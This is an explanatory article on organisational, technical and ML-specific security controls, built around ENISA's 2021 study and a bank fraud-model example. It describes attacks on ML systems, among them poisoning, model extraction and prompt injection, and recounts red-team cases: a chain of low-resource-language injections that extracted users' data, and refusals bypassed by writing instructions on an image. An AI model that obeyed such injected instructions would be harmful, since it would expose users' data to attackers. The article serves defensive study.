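# Organisational, technical and ML-specific security controls for machine learning systems

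## Security controls and the origin of the three categories

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a threat to a system. A machine learning (ML) system is a trained model together with its data, code, infrastructure and users. Security specialists often sort the controls for such systems into three groups. Organisational controls are rules, roles and processes that people follow, such as a procedure for reporting incidents. Classic technical controls are measures that engineers already use for ordinary software, such as scanning for known flaws. These two groups together are the conventional controls. ML-specific controls apply only to systems that learn from data. One example is adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns to withstand them.

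The division into organisational, technical and ML-specific controls comes from the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), whose *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) sets out 37 controls under these three headings.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and controls

An online shop's order page might depend on a software library that another company wrote. If a specially worded request can make the library return records from the customer database, that flaw is the vulnerability. The threat is that somebody sends such a request and copies the records. A scanner that compares the shop's libraries with public lists of known flaws is a classic technical control. A rule that a named employee must install security updates within a week is an organisational control. Without that rule, the scanner's warnings may not reach anyone responsible for acting on them.

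The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public glossary that defines security terms more broadly than everyday use does. A *threat* is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system, so it need not involve a determined attacker. The entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from different publications, many of which include weaknesses in a system's security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. Under those definitions, a shop that uses a flawed software library and has no one responsible for updates has one vulnerability in its software and another in its procedures.

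Controls protect three properties of a system and its information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody can alter it without authority, and availability means that authorised users can reach it when they need it.

Organisations usually select many of their controls from published lists called control catalogues. The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security in an organisation, and its companion, ISO/IEC 27002, lists controls with guidance on applying them. The American counterpart is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), a catalogue that is mandatory for US federal information systems.

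### What a machine learning system adds

Suppose a bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud. It trains the model on past customer transactions, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and retrains it every week to keep up with new spending habits and scams. The details of each new payment go to the model through an interface, which returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bank stops the payment.

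An older fraud system might have consisted of rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as "stop any payment above 2,000 euros to a new payee abroad". An auditor can read such a rule, and a programmer can correct it if it is wrong. The trained model instead relies on weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's scores agree reasonably well with the labels. These weights determine how the model treats every later payment, so nobody can check its behaviour just by reading the code.

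This gives the bank more to protect. The training data now determines some of the behaviour that program code used to determine, so a person who can alter the transactions or their labels can change the model's behaviour without touching any software. Each weekly retraining is a new opportunity to do this. A thief who copies the weights can run the model in private and look for payments that it would let through. The scores can also reveal something about the customers whose transactions were used in training.

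*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST reference work on such attacks, traces these extra openings to the statistical, data-based nature of ML. It adds that many AI systems also remain open to attacks that closely resemble traditional ones, including attacks on the platforms they run on. Like the online shop, the bank's fraud model depends on software libraries, and a flaw in one of them would be just as serious.

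### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For example, a thief with a stolen card might split one large purchase into several small ones, at times and in shops typical of the owner, so that every payment scores below the bank's fraud threshold.

Poisoning means corrupting training data or a model so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a fraud ring could make hundreds of small, undisputed payments to a merchant it controls, so that a fraud-detection model learns to treat that merchant as safe at its next weekly retraining.

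In an oracle attack, the attacker queries a model repeatedly to learn about its parameters or its training data. Someone with access to the bank's interface could vary one detail of a payment at a time, record the scores and use them to build a working imitation of the model.

Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The fraud-scoring model doesn't take instructions in words. But if the bank added a language model to summarise disputed payments for staff, a fraudster could write a command in the payment reference.

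Poisoning mostly happens during training, whereas the other three attacks target a model already in use. ENISA notes that an oracle attack can help an attacker prepare for evasion or poisoning, since an attacker who understands the model knows better what to change. Terms vary between publications. Vassilev and colleagues place most of what ENISA calls "oracle" attacks under "privacy compromise", which includes attacks that extract the model itself as well as attacks that expose its training data.

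### How ENISA arrived at three categories

The 2021 study built on ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which had mapped the assets in an AI system and the threats to them. The 2020 report distinguished the security of AI systems from the use of AI to defend computer networks and the use of AI by criminals. It also listed the development of specific controls to secure AI among the tasks ahead. A working group advised ENISA on both publications. According to ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement that accompanied the 2021 study, the group's members came from European Commission departments, Europol, the European Defence Agency, the standards body ETSI, universities and industry.

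For the 2021 study, ENISA analysed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security. In the first of three stages, it selected 40 common algorithms and grouped them by the problem they address, the type of data they use and how they learn.

The next stage was a list of threats. The 2020 publication supplied the starting point, and the literature and the working group supplied the rest. ENISA ended with six main threats:

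- evasion
- oracle attacks
- poisoning
- disclosure of the model or its data
- compromise of a component of the ML application, such as an open-source library
- failure or malfunction of the application

Seven sub-threats fall under these. Some are specific to ML, such as the "sponge example", an input that an attacker designs to make the model compute for as long as possible. Others, such as human error or a project team's failure to report an incident, could occur in any organisation. ENISA excluded threats to the supporting infrastructure from the analysis.

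ENISA then linked each threat to the vulnerabilities that make it possible, and in the last stage it linked each vulnerability to one or more controls. For poisoning, one vulnerability is poor management of access rights, for which the organisational control is role-based access control, which gives people only the rights their job requires. Another is the use of uncontrolled data, for which the technical control is to check all the data the model uses. A third is the lack of any check for poisoning, for which the ML-specific control is to test the trained model before it goes into production and regularly afterwards. At the bank, this would mean that a marketing analyst cannot edit fraud labels, somebody verifies where each week's transactions came from, and the newly trained model has to pass a test before it replaces the old one.

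The same vulnerability often underlies several threats. For example, poor management of access rights appears under oracle attacks, poisoning, disclosure, compromise of components and human error. Listing the controls by threat would therefore have repeated many of them, which may be one reason ENISA arranged them differently. ENISA says only that it divided the controls "for ease of reading". The table shows ENISA's definition of each category and the number of controls in it.

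| Category | ENISA's definition | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational and policy | "more traditional security controls, either organisational or linked to security policies" | 11 |
| Technical | "more classic technical security controls" | 10 |
| Specific to ML | "security controls that are specific to applications using ML" | 16 |

There are 37 controls in total, or 35 without the two sub-controls in the technical category. Both sub-controls belong to the control on checking data. One covers the reliability of sources, and the other covers removing suspicious samples from the training set.

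ENISA also marked the stages of a model's life at which each control applies, from data collection through training to monitoring. All 11 organisational controls apply at all ten stages, but only four of the 16 ML-specific controls do. Most of the others apply at particular stages, such as choosing a model design or preparing training data. For the bank, a rule about access rights applies all week, while a method for enlarging the training set matters mainly when the team assembles data for the next retraining.

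The three definitions are thin. They rely on comparisons such as "more traditional" and "more classic", and ENISA gives no test for deciding where an unfamiliar control belongs. The sources behind the controls are a better guide to what ENISA meant. An annex gives examples of how to carry out each control. The examples for conventional controls come from the ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 family or from SP 800-53, while those for ML-specific controls come from the research literature. The ML-specific controls were therefore roughly those that the standards did not yet describe in 2021 and that a security team had to look for in academic papers.

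ENISA's study gives two accounts of how it compiled its list of controls. In the summary, ENISA starts from the mainstream standards, finds that conventional controls need a complement, and turns to the research literature for measures tailored to ML. In the section on method, ENISA first gathers controls from its literature review and then adds conventional ones from the standards, because ML-specific measures alone would have shown only part of the security work that ML applications need. The resulting list is the same, but the section on method makes clear that ENISA deliberately included the conventional controls, and that a list drawn only from research on attacks against models would probably have left most of them out.

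The study's age limits its use. ENISA published it in December 2021, before language models that browse the web or run commands came into general use. Its 40 algorithms include GPT-3, a model that produces text, but ENISA recorded the model's task as classification, as it did for image-recognition networks. The listed threats do not include prompt injection. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were treating direct and indirect prompt injection as major classes of attack, and they described language models that could access company databases and take actions in the world. ENISA itself called the subject emerging and urged readers to keep watching for new threats and controls. The 2021 list remains the source of the three-way classification, but a team choosing controls today also needs newer guidance.

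## The argument for dividing controls this way

"Ease of reading", the only reason ENISA gives for its three categories, would justify almost any arrangement of the 37 controls. The study itself and later work on attacks contain the material for a stronger argument, which has five premises:

1. An ML system is also ordinary software and has the weaknesses of ordinary software.
2. Some of its weaknesses come from learning itself, and nobody can patch them like a coding error.
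3. Conventional controls do not remove those weaknesses.
4. ML-specific controls alone leave the ordinary routes of attack open.
5. The three groups of controls differ in who carries them out, how a team shows that they work, and how mature they are.

If the first four premises are true, a team that protects an ML system needs both conventional and ML-specific controls. But one long list could hold both, and those premises give no reason to separate organisational controls from classic technical ones. Only the differences in the fifth premise can justify three groups instead of one or two.

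### Ordinary flaws and learned ones

An ML system is also software. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes a typical AI product as a software system built around data, models, prompts, tools and conventional infrastructure. Any of these parts can have an ordinary flaw.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Microsoft's AI red team, a group of employees who attack the company's AI products to find weaknesses. The team examined a service that processes videos with generative AI and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could exploit FFmpeg, rather than the model, to make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. The service's developers fixed this without changing the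 model, by installing a secure version of FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment without network access.

Prompt injection differs in that there is no faulty line of code to correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link, and the assistant may obey, because language models struggle to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process. The same ability to follow written instructions makes the model useful. When the red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also have made their safety training easier to bypass.

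Developers can filter the inputs, or train a model to give some instructions priority over others. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, such measures reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, so a team should assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance above zero of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The result shows only that such a prompt exists. Training can make a harmful output rarer and the successful prompt harder to find, so an attacker might need more time or money to find it than the attack is worth.

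The second premise therefore allows that a model can be improved. The bank from the earlier examples could retrain its fraud model on purchases that thieves had split into small payments, and the model would probably catch more of them. But retraining adjusts many weights at once, so it may also change how the model scores other payments, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will catch the next trick. An engineer who replaces a flawed library can at least confirm that the known flaw is gone.

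One objection is that this difference is temporary. Programmers once considered it specialist work to stop a web form from passing commands to a database, but now they do it routinely. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect a similar change for prompt injection. They compare it to the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, in which a program writes data beyond the memory reserved for it, letting an attacker overwrite other parts of memory. Layers of defence and more careful design have largely contained buffer overflows but have not eliminated them.

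The objection is right about individual controls. ENISA's third group consisted roughly of measures that the standards did not yet describe in 2021, so a control leaves the group once a standard describes it. But the comparison with buffer overflows is only partly reassuring. A programmer can correct a buffer overflow at the place in the program where the error occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no date in their forecast for prompt injection, and they describe no equivalent repair. ML-specific controls may well become routine, but they would still differ from a software update as long as a team can only estimate how often they work.

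### What conventional controls leave open

An annex to ENISA's study lists the controls for each threat, which allows a rough test of the third and fourth premises. The table below matches each control in the annex with its category in ENISA's main list and gives the totals. ENISA doesn't publish these totals, which come from adding up the entries in its tables and exclude sub-threats.

| Threat | ML-specific | Classic technical | Organisational | Total |
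|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Oracle attacks | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Poisoning | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Compromise of components | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

The evasion row omits one entry that is clearly a misprint, because ENISA listed a vulnerability (the lack of a process for keeping the application's components secure) instead of a control. Elsewhere the annex pairs this vulnerability with an ML-specific control, so the intended figure may have been seven out of nine. The sub-threat in which the attacker knows the model's internals adds two more controls for evasion, both ML-specific.

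For evasion, the two conventional controls are more informative than the numbers. One is to include ML applications in the organisation's processes for detecting and responding to incidents. The other is to assess the model's exposure, which is greater if, for instance, the team downloaded it from the internet. At the bank, incident response could help staff notice a wave of split purchases and limit the losses. The bank could also learn from an exposure assessment that thieves can study the same model at home. Neither control would change the score the model gives a split purchase, so the third premise holds here.

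The argument is weaker for poisoning, where eight of the 13 controls are conventional. Access rights and checks on data sources can close some routes completely, but they do little against the fraud ring that pays its own merchant, because the ring never touches the bank's database and its payments create genuine records.

These counts reflect ENISA's judgement about which controls matter, and they weight minor and important controls equally. ENISA also classes security awareness training and the regular review of security levels as "specific to ML", although both look organisational. Counting both as organisational would reduce the ML-specific share to five of eight for evasion, three of seven for oracle attacks, three of 13 for poisoning and two of 15 for compromised components. Evasion would still have the highest share of ML-specific controls, and compromised components the lowest.

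A more basic objection is that AI is just software and needs no third group of controls. The best evidence for this view is what attackers do in practice. Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who computes gradients. A gradient shows how a slight change to each part of the input would change the model's output, so an attacker can use it to find a small change that produces a wrong answer. These attacks typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give.

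Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial ML. At a conference in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real web pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. Among 100 samples that might have been deliberate evasion, the researchers found tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo.

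In 2021, a competition asked teams to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, which suggests that the number of queries doesn't reflect how much time an attacker spends.

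Apruzzese and colleagues qualified the claim in their title, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The phishing samples include only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed a skilled attack that left the detector confident and wrong.

Later work extends the objection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and pairs them with changes to the surrounding system that could have reduced the risk. In some cases, academics had staged the attack without malice, and it was unclear who would want to carry it out for real. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026)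 makes a similar case about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and are not meant to query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, which limits what an attacker can alter. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks require substantial resources in this field and bring little benefit. However, its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors, not on new evidence.

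A survey of 271 people who build AI systems gives a more mixed picture. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked them 43 questions to find out whether the conditions that researchers assume for six well-known attacks exist in companies: poisoning, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), evasion, model theft and two ways of extracting facts about the training data. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities.

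All six proved relevant in practice. But researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than is realistic, such as control over a large share of the training data or a very large number of queries. If an attacker can reach only 1% of a company's data, for example, most published poisoning attacks won't work as described. Grosse and colleagues still concluded that companies need defences, because some attacks require little access. Their questions about access measure how many systems an attacker could reach, not how many attackers have tried.

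This evidence weakens the case for some ML-specific controls, above all costly defences against gradient attacks, but it doesn't show that ordinary controls are enough. A criminal can carry out an evasion attack without any mathematics by stretching a logo until a phishing detector fails to recognise it. Scanning the detector's software for known flaws would not reveal this weakness, because it lies in what the model learned about logos. Microsoft's red team found a similar weakness in a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image.

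The surrounding system can still make evasion much harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine ML with other techniques. An attacker has to get past every layer, and the first ones aim to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. A bank could likewise limit how many payments one account can attempt in an hour. The limit wouldn't fix the model's weakness, but it would give a thief fewer chances to find it. The third premise is therefore sound only if "remove" means remove entirely, because conventional controls can greatly reduce the risk from a weakness that they don't remove.

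### What ML-specific controls leave open

ENISA lists 15 controls against the compromise of components, and 11 of them are conventional. The outdated copy of FFmpeg shows why conventional controls are needed. Even if Microsoft's developers had trained the model on every known kind of misleading video, the uploaded file would still have reached the internal systems. Grosse and colleagues likewise list the code libraries that practitioners use among the things that matter for security.

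Another case involved the way language models send replies to users, in short pieces of text called tokens. Researchers found that an eavesdropper could learn the length of each token sent by GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, even though the connection was encrypted. From the lengths alone, the eavesdropper could accurately reconstruct replies and infer what private conversations were about. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that the attack used no weakness in the model, and that only a more secure method of transmission could counter it.

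Their wider evidence comes from more than 80 operations on over 100 Microsoft products between 2021 and October 2024. The team tested both models on their own and the applications built around them. It found that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better, and that the most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses.

In one operation, the testers wrote prompt injections in a language with little training data and used them to identify internal functions of the application. They then used an injection to make the model write a script that ran those functions. Finally, they executed the script and extracted users' private data. A model that resisted the injections would have stopped this attack early. Tight limits on what a script from the model may run or read would also have stopped it, even if the model had obeyed every instruction. A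 team with only one of these defences depends entirely on that defence working.

The study cannot show how common each kind of weakness is, because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count their findings by type. Of their five detailed cases, only the one about FFmpeg concerns a conventional flaw. The other four concern what models produce, such as biased images or persuasive talk for a scam, and some of those are questions of safety more than security. All the products belonged to one company, and the attackers were its employees. Their success shows that an attack is possible, but not how often criminals attempt it. Showing that an attack is possible is enough to support the fourth premise, which is only that ordinary routes stay open.

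### Who does the work, and how they show that it works

Suppose the bank has a rule that employees lose access to the training data on the day they leave. Managers and the personnel department carry it out, and an auditor can check it by comparing the list of leavers with the list of active accounts. Engineers handle classic technical controls, such as scanning for flawed libraries. They can show that the scanner is running, covers every server and finds a flaw planted as a test.

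Data scientists who train the fraud model to withstand altered payments have to show the training's effect with statistics. If the model stops 940 of 1,000 randomly sampled altered payments, its estimated success rate is 94%, plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The estimate applies only to payments altered in the same way as the sample. It is also a poor guide to how well the model would stop a determined fraudster, who doesn't choose payments at random and can keep repeating one that got through.

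OWASP AI Exchange says that evaluation "characterizes behaviour; it does not prove correctness". It advises teams to record the test data, model version, configuration and assumed attacker with every result, because a change in any of them may change the outcome. Audits and scans have gaps too. For example, a scanner for published flaws misses unpublished ones. But a flawed library stays flawed from one scan to the next, whereas a language model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Microsoft's red team therefore uses software to repeat attacks at scale and estimate how likely a failure is.

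As for maturity, ENISA found in 2021 that the ML-specific controls had no standard method of evaluation, which made them hard to compare. It warned that attackers may get around a defence by adapting to it, and adaptive attacks have since defeated many such defences. The conventional controls already had published standards and auditors used to checking them. ENISA also observed that data science teams had paid little attention to cybersecurity for many years.

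*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reported that almost 90% of companies and government bodies in a survey said they were not equipped to protect their ML models. Most organisations that worried about ML security didn't know how to begin.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies from those years. In interviews at 28 organisations, most ML engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure ML systems. A study of 72 people found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because the participants prioritised making their systems work. Another 21 interviews suggested that people had too little exposure to such attacks and to the tools for dealing with them.

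Kakkad and colleagues also ran a survey, in which concern about attacks on ML was associated with a background in security but not with a background in ML. That would fit the fifth premise, since it suggests that the people best placed to carry out ML-specific controls are not the ones who worry about attacks. However, the evidence is very thin. Only 12 professionals took part, some recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. The association with concern was statistically significant at the usual threshold for an education in security (p = 0.035) but narrowly missed it for an education in ML (p = 0.056). Only five of the 12 had studied ML, and in groups that small one different answer could have reversed the result.

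The fifth premise is true of typical controls but doubtful for some others. ENISA puts awareness training in its ML-specific group, yet a personnel department can organise it and an auditor can check the attendance list. ENISA puts the removal of suspicious training samples in the technical group, although data scientists do this work and need statistics to show its effect. The differences in staff and evidence are a good reason to have three groups, but they don't always match ENISA's groups.

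A separate group for ML-specific controls could also do harm if ML specialists treat it as their whole job and neglect the basics. There are signs of such neglect. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that many discussions of generative AI security overlook existing vulnerabilities, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already pointed out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial ML among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Seventy-eight of the 88 considered only deep learning, although real systems often combine it with simpler methods and non-ML components.

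None of these studies compares teams with a separate ML group to teams without one, so they cannot show that the division causes the neglect. An earlier study of small companies, which Kakkad and colleagues cite, points to the opposite problem. Its participants often confused attacks on ML with other security threats. For such a team, a list that names both kinds of control might be a useful reminder that it needs both.

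The danger is greatest when the ML-specific controls are shared without the other two groups. A bank that gives its data scientists only those 16 controls, and assumes that someone else is handling the rest, may find that nobody is updating the fraud system's libraries. ENISA avoids this by listing all three groups together, and OWASP AI Exchange does so by giving conventional threats a main section of its guide. An overlay can keep the controls together without a third group by adjusting a selection from an ordinary control catalogue and adding what an ML system needs.

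## Organisational and policy controls

An organisational control consists of a rule, a person responsible for carrying it out, and a record that an auditor can check. At the bank, the rule might be that no retrained fraud model goes live without approval. The head of fraud operations might be responsible for carrying it out, and the record would be a dated approval for each version of the model. If nobody is named, the decision may fall to whoever is on shift. Nobody can establish afterwards whether anyone approved the model unless there is a record.

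Most of ENISA's definitions of its 11 organisational controls contain only a rule. For example, one requires that applications using ML comply with existing security policies. An organisation that adopts the list has to decide for itself who is responsible for each control and what records to keep.

### Security and the governance of AI

AI governance in general also uses policies, roles and records, but it has wider aims. OWASP's *General controls*, a chapter of the AI Exchange guide, separates an "AI program" from a "security program". The security programme deals with risks to AI, such as the theft of a model. The AI programme also covers risks that AI creates for other people. As part of this programme, an organisation checks before a project starts whether the law permits the use, whether it can sufficiently limit bias against protected groups, and whether the problem needs AI.

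If the bank's model blocks migrants' payments to their families far more often than other payments, that may be unfair and even unlawful, although nobody has attacked the system. If a thief copies the model's weights, the bank has a security problem even if the model treats customers fairly.

Legal compliance and security programmes overlap in practice, since both require a list of the organisation's models. ENISA's ML-specific controls also include one against bias, although ENISA notes that bias is not the subject of its study. Still, legal compliance is a poor substitute for a security programme. OWASP points out that the EU AI Act does not cover the risk of losing company secrets, so a bank that used the Act as its only checklist could overlook the theft of its model weights.

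### Old controls with a new scope

ENISA lists the 11 controls without subdividing them. They fall fairly naturally into four groups:

| Group | ENISA's controls |
|---|---|
| Access and identity | Role-based access control; compliance with policies on identity, authentication and access |
| Policies, law and documentation | Compliance with security policies; ML-specific points in those policies; assessment of applicable laws; documentation of AI projects |
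| Asset inventory and data security | Inclusion in asset management; compliance with data security requirements |
| Incident response, security operations and resilience | Inclusion in incident detection and response; protection policies and security operations; inclusion in the cyber-resilience strategy |

Nine of the 11 definitions open with a form of "as all applications" or "as for all projects". The exceptions are role-based access control and the addition of ML-specific points to existing policies. The controls are therefore established ones that now also have to cover ML systems. OWASP similarly recommends that organisations extend their existing policies, risk analyses and inventories, and sees no need for an isolated secure development framework for AI.

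Applying existing security policies to machine learning systems saves an organisation from running two sets of procedures. But a policy for "all applications" may appear to cover a model before anyone has decided how it applies to one. For example, many companies require a second person to approve any change to software in use. When a bank retrains its fraud model, the system's behaviour changes even though no programmer edits any code, so the policy has to state that retraining counts as a change.

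The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which works through questions of this kind by applying the government's voluntary code to several scenarios. In one scenario, much like the bank's, a company further trains an openly available model to detect fraudulent transactions.

### Access and identity

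ENISA recommends role-based access control for every component of an ML system, including the host machines, the model's configuration and code, and the training data. ENISA classes this control as organisational, although software enforces it. The roles include end users, who may submit inputs but should not be able to access the configuration. The companion control on identity includes strong authentication and the removal of accounts when employees leave.

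The bank has to define the roles for work on the fraud model. In Sotiropoulos's scheme, data scientists have access to the training data and ML engineers have permission to tune the model. The bank should also separate the people who label transactions from those who release models. An analyst who could do both might mark an accomplice's fraudulent payments as legitimate, retrain the model and put it into service without anyone else checking it. With the roles separated, the analyst would also need a colleague to collude or be careless.

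Separation of duties needs to cover automated processes as well as people. A program that retrains a model every week, for example, has its own account, with permission to read the labels and perhaps to replace the model. If every analyst can edit the program's script, every analyst effectively has those permissions too. Sotiropoulos therefore applies the restrictions to both people and automated processes, and requires approvals before an automated process changes critical data or models.

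A small team may not have enough people for all these roles. It could still require a second person to approve each release, since that is when a bad label starts to affect customers.

### Policies, law and documentation

ENISA's documentation control covers the reasons for design choices, the system's architecture and maintenance, and the assumptions about how people will use the model. These assumptions matter more than they would for a hand-written rule because they may not be visible anywhere else. If the bank trained its model only on card payments, the bank should document that. Otherwise, another department might use the model for transfers between accounts, where its scores could be badly wrong.

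Thresholds also belong in the documentation. Raising the bank's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 for stopping a payment lets more payments through, even though the model's weights stay the same. Sotiropoulos recommends reassessing evasion risks whenever a team changes the detection thresholds or the transaction features the model uses.

ENISA advises teams to assess the applicable laws as early as possible and to repeat the assessment regularly. The EU AI Act, for example, was still a proposal when ENISA cited it in 2021 and has since become law. For fraud detection in Britain, Sotiropoulos lists the payment card security standard, the financial regulator's rules and Article 22 of the UK's data protection law. That article gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A bank may therefore need staff who can understand and overrule the model,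 and its policy should name those staff.

Policies also have to address people who misuse legitimate access. In the fraud scenario, employees could use the system to monitor someone's spending without consent. Sotiropoulos suggests explicitly banning this, training employees on the ban and auditing compliance. Technical limits on access would help only partly, because these employees need to see transactions to do their jobs.

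### Asset inventory and data security

OWASP lists 12 kinds of AI asset, including training and test data, model weights, experiment records, and data or models from outside suppliers. An ordinary inventory would list a bank's fraud-detection application and the server it runs on, but omit much of what an attacker might want to steal or alter.

The links between these assets matter as much as the assets themselves. Sotiropoulos recommends a register that records each model's version, source, datasets, retraining history and software libraries. With weekly retraining, the bank would add 52 versions a year. If it discovered in June that a contractor had taken bribes in March to mislabel payments, the register would show which versions were trained on those labels. Without the register, the bank would have to distrust every version since March, and it might not notice that the bad labels were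 still in the data for next week's retraining.

The accuracy of an AI inventory depends on what people report. OWASP suggests that organisations begin by surveying staff about their current use of AI and their ideas for it. Employees may leave out tools they would rather not mention, so an organisation could compare their answers with its purchasing records.

The data security control requires rules on classification, encryption and data quality throughout the data's life. OWASP notes that conventional software engineers normally avoid working with sensitive data, whereas AI development typically involves it. If the bank bans customer data outside the live system, it may need to change that rule, which would stop it from training its model. Sotiropoulos suggests using anonymised or artificial transactions in development where possible. Where the team needs real transactions, the bank should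 protect the training environment about as strictly as the live system.

### Incident response, security operations and resilience

The security operations control extends routine work such as backups and malware protection to ML systems. Incident response requires suitable logs, rules for detecting attacks and a response team that knows enough about the system to act. The resilience control covers keeping the service running, or restoring it, after an attack.

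ENISA's practical examples for incident response and resilience are of limited use, and none would help a team recognise a poisoned model. Its annex gives the same four for both: a business continuity plan, a disaster recovery plan, a backup strategy and a public relations plan.

In Sotiropoulos's fraud scenario, a 20% rise in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds anomalies such as skewed entries, and reverts to an earlier version of the model. It also notifies other teams and adds stricter data checks.

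The sequence is sensible, but the trigger would miss some poisoning. The fraud ring that pays its own merchant wants the model to raise fewer alarms, so fraud signals would fall if the attack worked. To catch this, the bank could run the old and new models on the same payments after each retraining and look for merchants whose scores have dropped sharply. It would need to log these comparisons, the source of each transaction and who changed which label. The label log could help the bank identify a dishonest analyst, but not the ring, which changes no labels.

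The incident plan must also specify who may roll the model back. This is a harder decision than restoring a damaged file, because an older model is worse at detecting the latest scams. But if a committee has to meet first, a poisoned model may keep approving fraudulent payments all weekend. The bank could let the duty manager restore the last approved version immediately and require the head of data science to approve any later replacement.

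There may be no safe version to restore. If the bank keeps four weekly versions and the poisoning began six weeks ago, all four are suspect. The bank therefore needs to keep old versions and their data for longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden. Sotiropoulos recommends backups of clean data and models, but accepts that a team may have to train a new model. In the meantime, the guide suggests manual procedures. At the bank, staff could review the largest payments and bring back a few hand-written rules.

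Some incidents also trigger legal reporting requirements. OWASP mentions those of the EU AI Act and of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which may apply while engineers are still dealing with the attack. If the response plan names the person who reports to the authorities, the engineers can keep working on the attack.

### How many organisations have these controls

The best recent evidence is the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026). Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of UK businesses and charities for DSIT and the Home Office between August and December 2025. Of the businesses, 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of that group, or about 7% of all businesses, had practices or processes to manage AI's cyber risks. The law firm Alston & Bird adds in its summary of the survey that a third of businesses had no plans to introduce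 such practices.

The 24% probably understates how well companies already using AI prepare, since those only considering it have less reason to have rules for it. The figure also covers any kind of practice, so it doesn't show how many organisations have an AI inventory or restrict access to their models.

There seem to be no official figures for AI inventories or AI-specific incident plans, and the nearest figures cover general incident preparation. DSIT found that 39% of businesses had assigned roles for responding to an incident and 34% had written guidance on whom to notify. A quarter had a formal response plan, ranging from 21% of micro businesses to 76% of large ones. Most British businesses are very small, so the figure for large businesses is a better guide to what a bank would have. Even so, almost a quarter of large businesses had no formal plan they could extend to a model.

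Figures about AI access controls come mainly from a vendor, IBM, which sponsors, analyses and publishes an annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute does the research. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* notes that IBM also sells identity, encryption and security automation products. For the 2026 edition, the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*.

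IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of these organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Joos (2026) reported that 92% of that group lacked adequate access controls for AI. The corresponding figures in IBM (2025) were 13% and 97%, from 600 organisations, so the 97% is a share of fewer than 80 organisations.

These percentages don't show that weak access controls caused the breaches. Every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach of some kind, so there is no comparison with organisations that had not. A company that has just had a breach may also be more likely to call its own controls inadequate.

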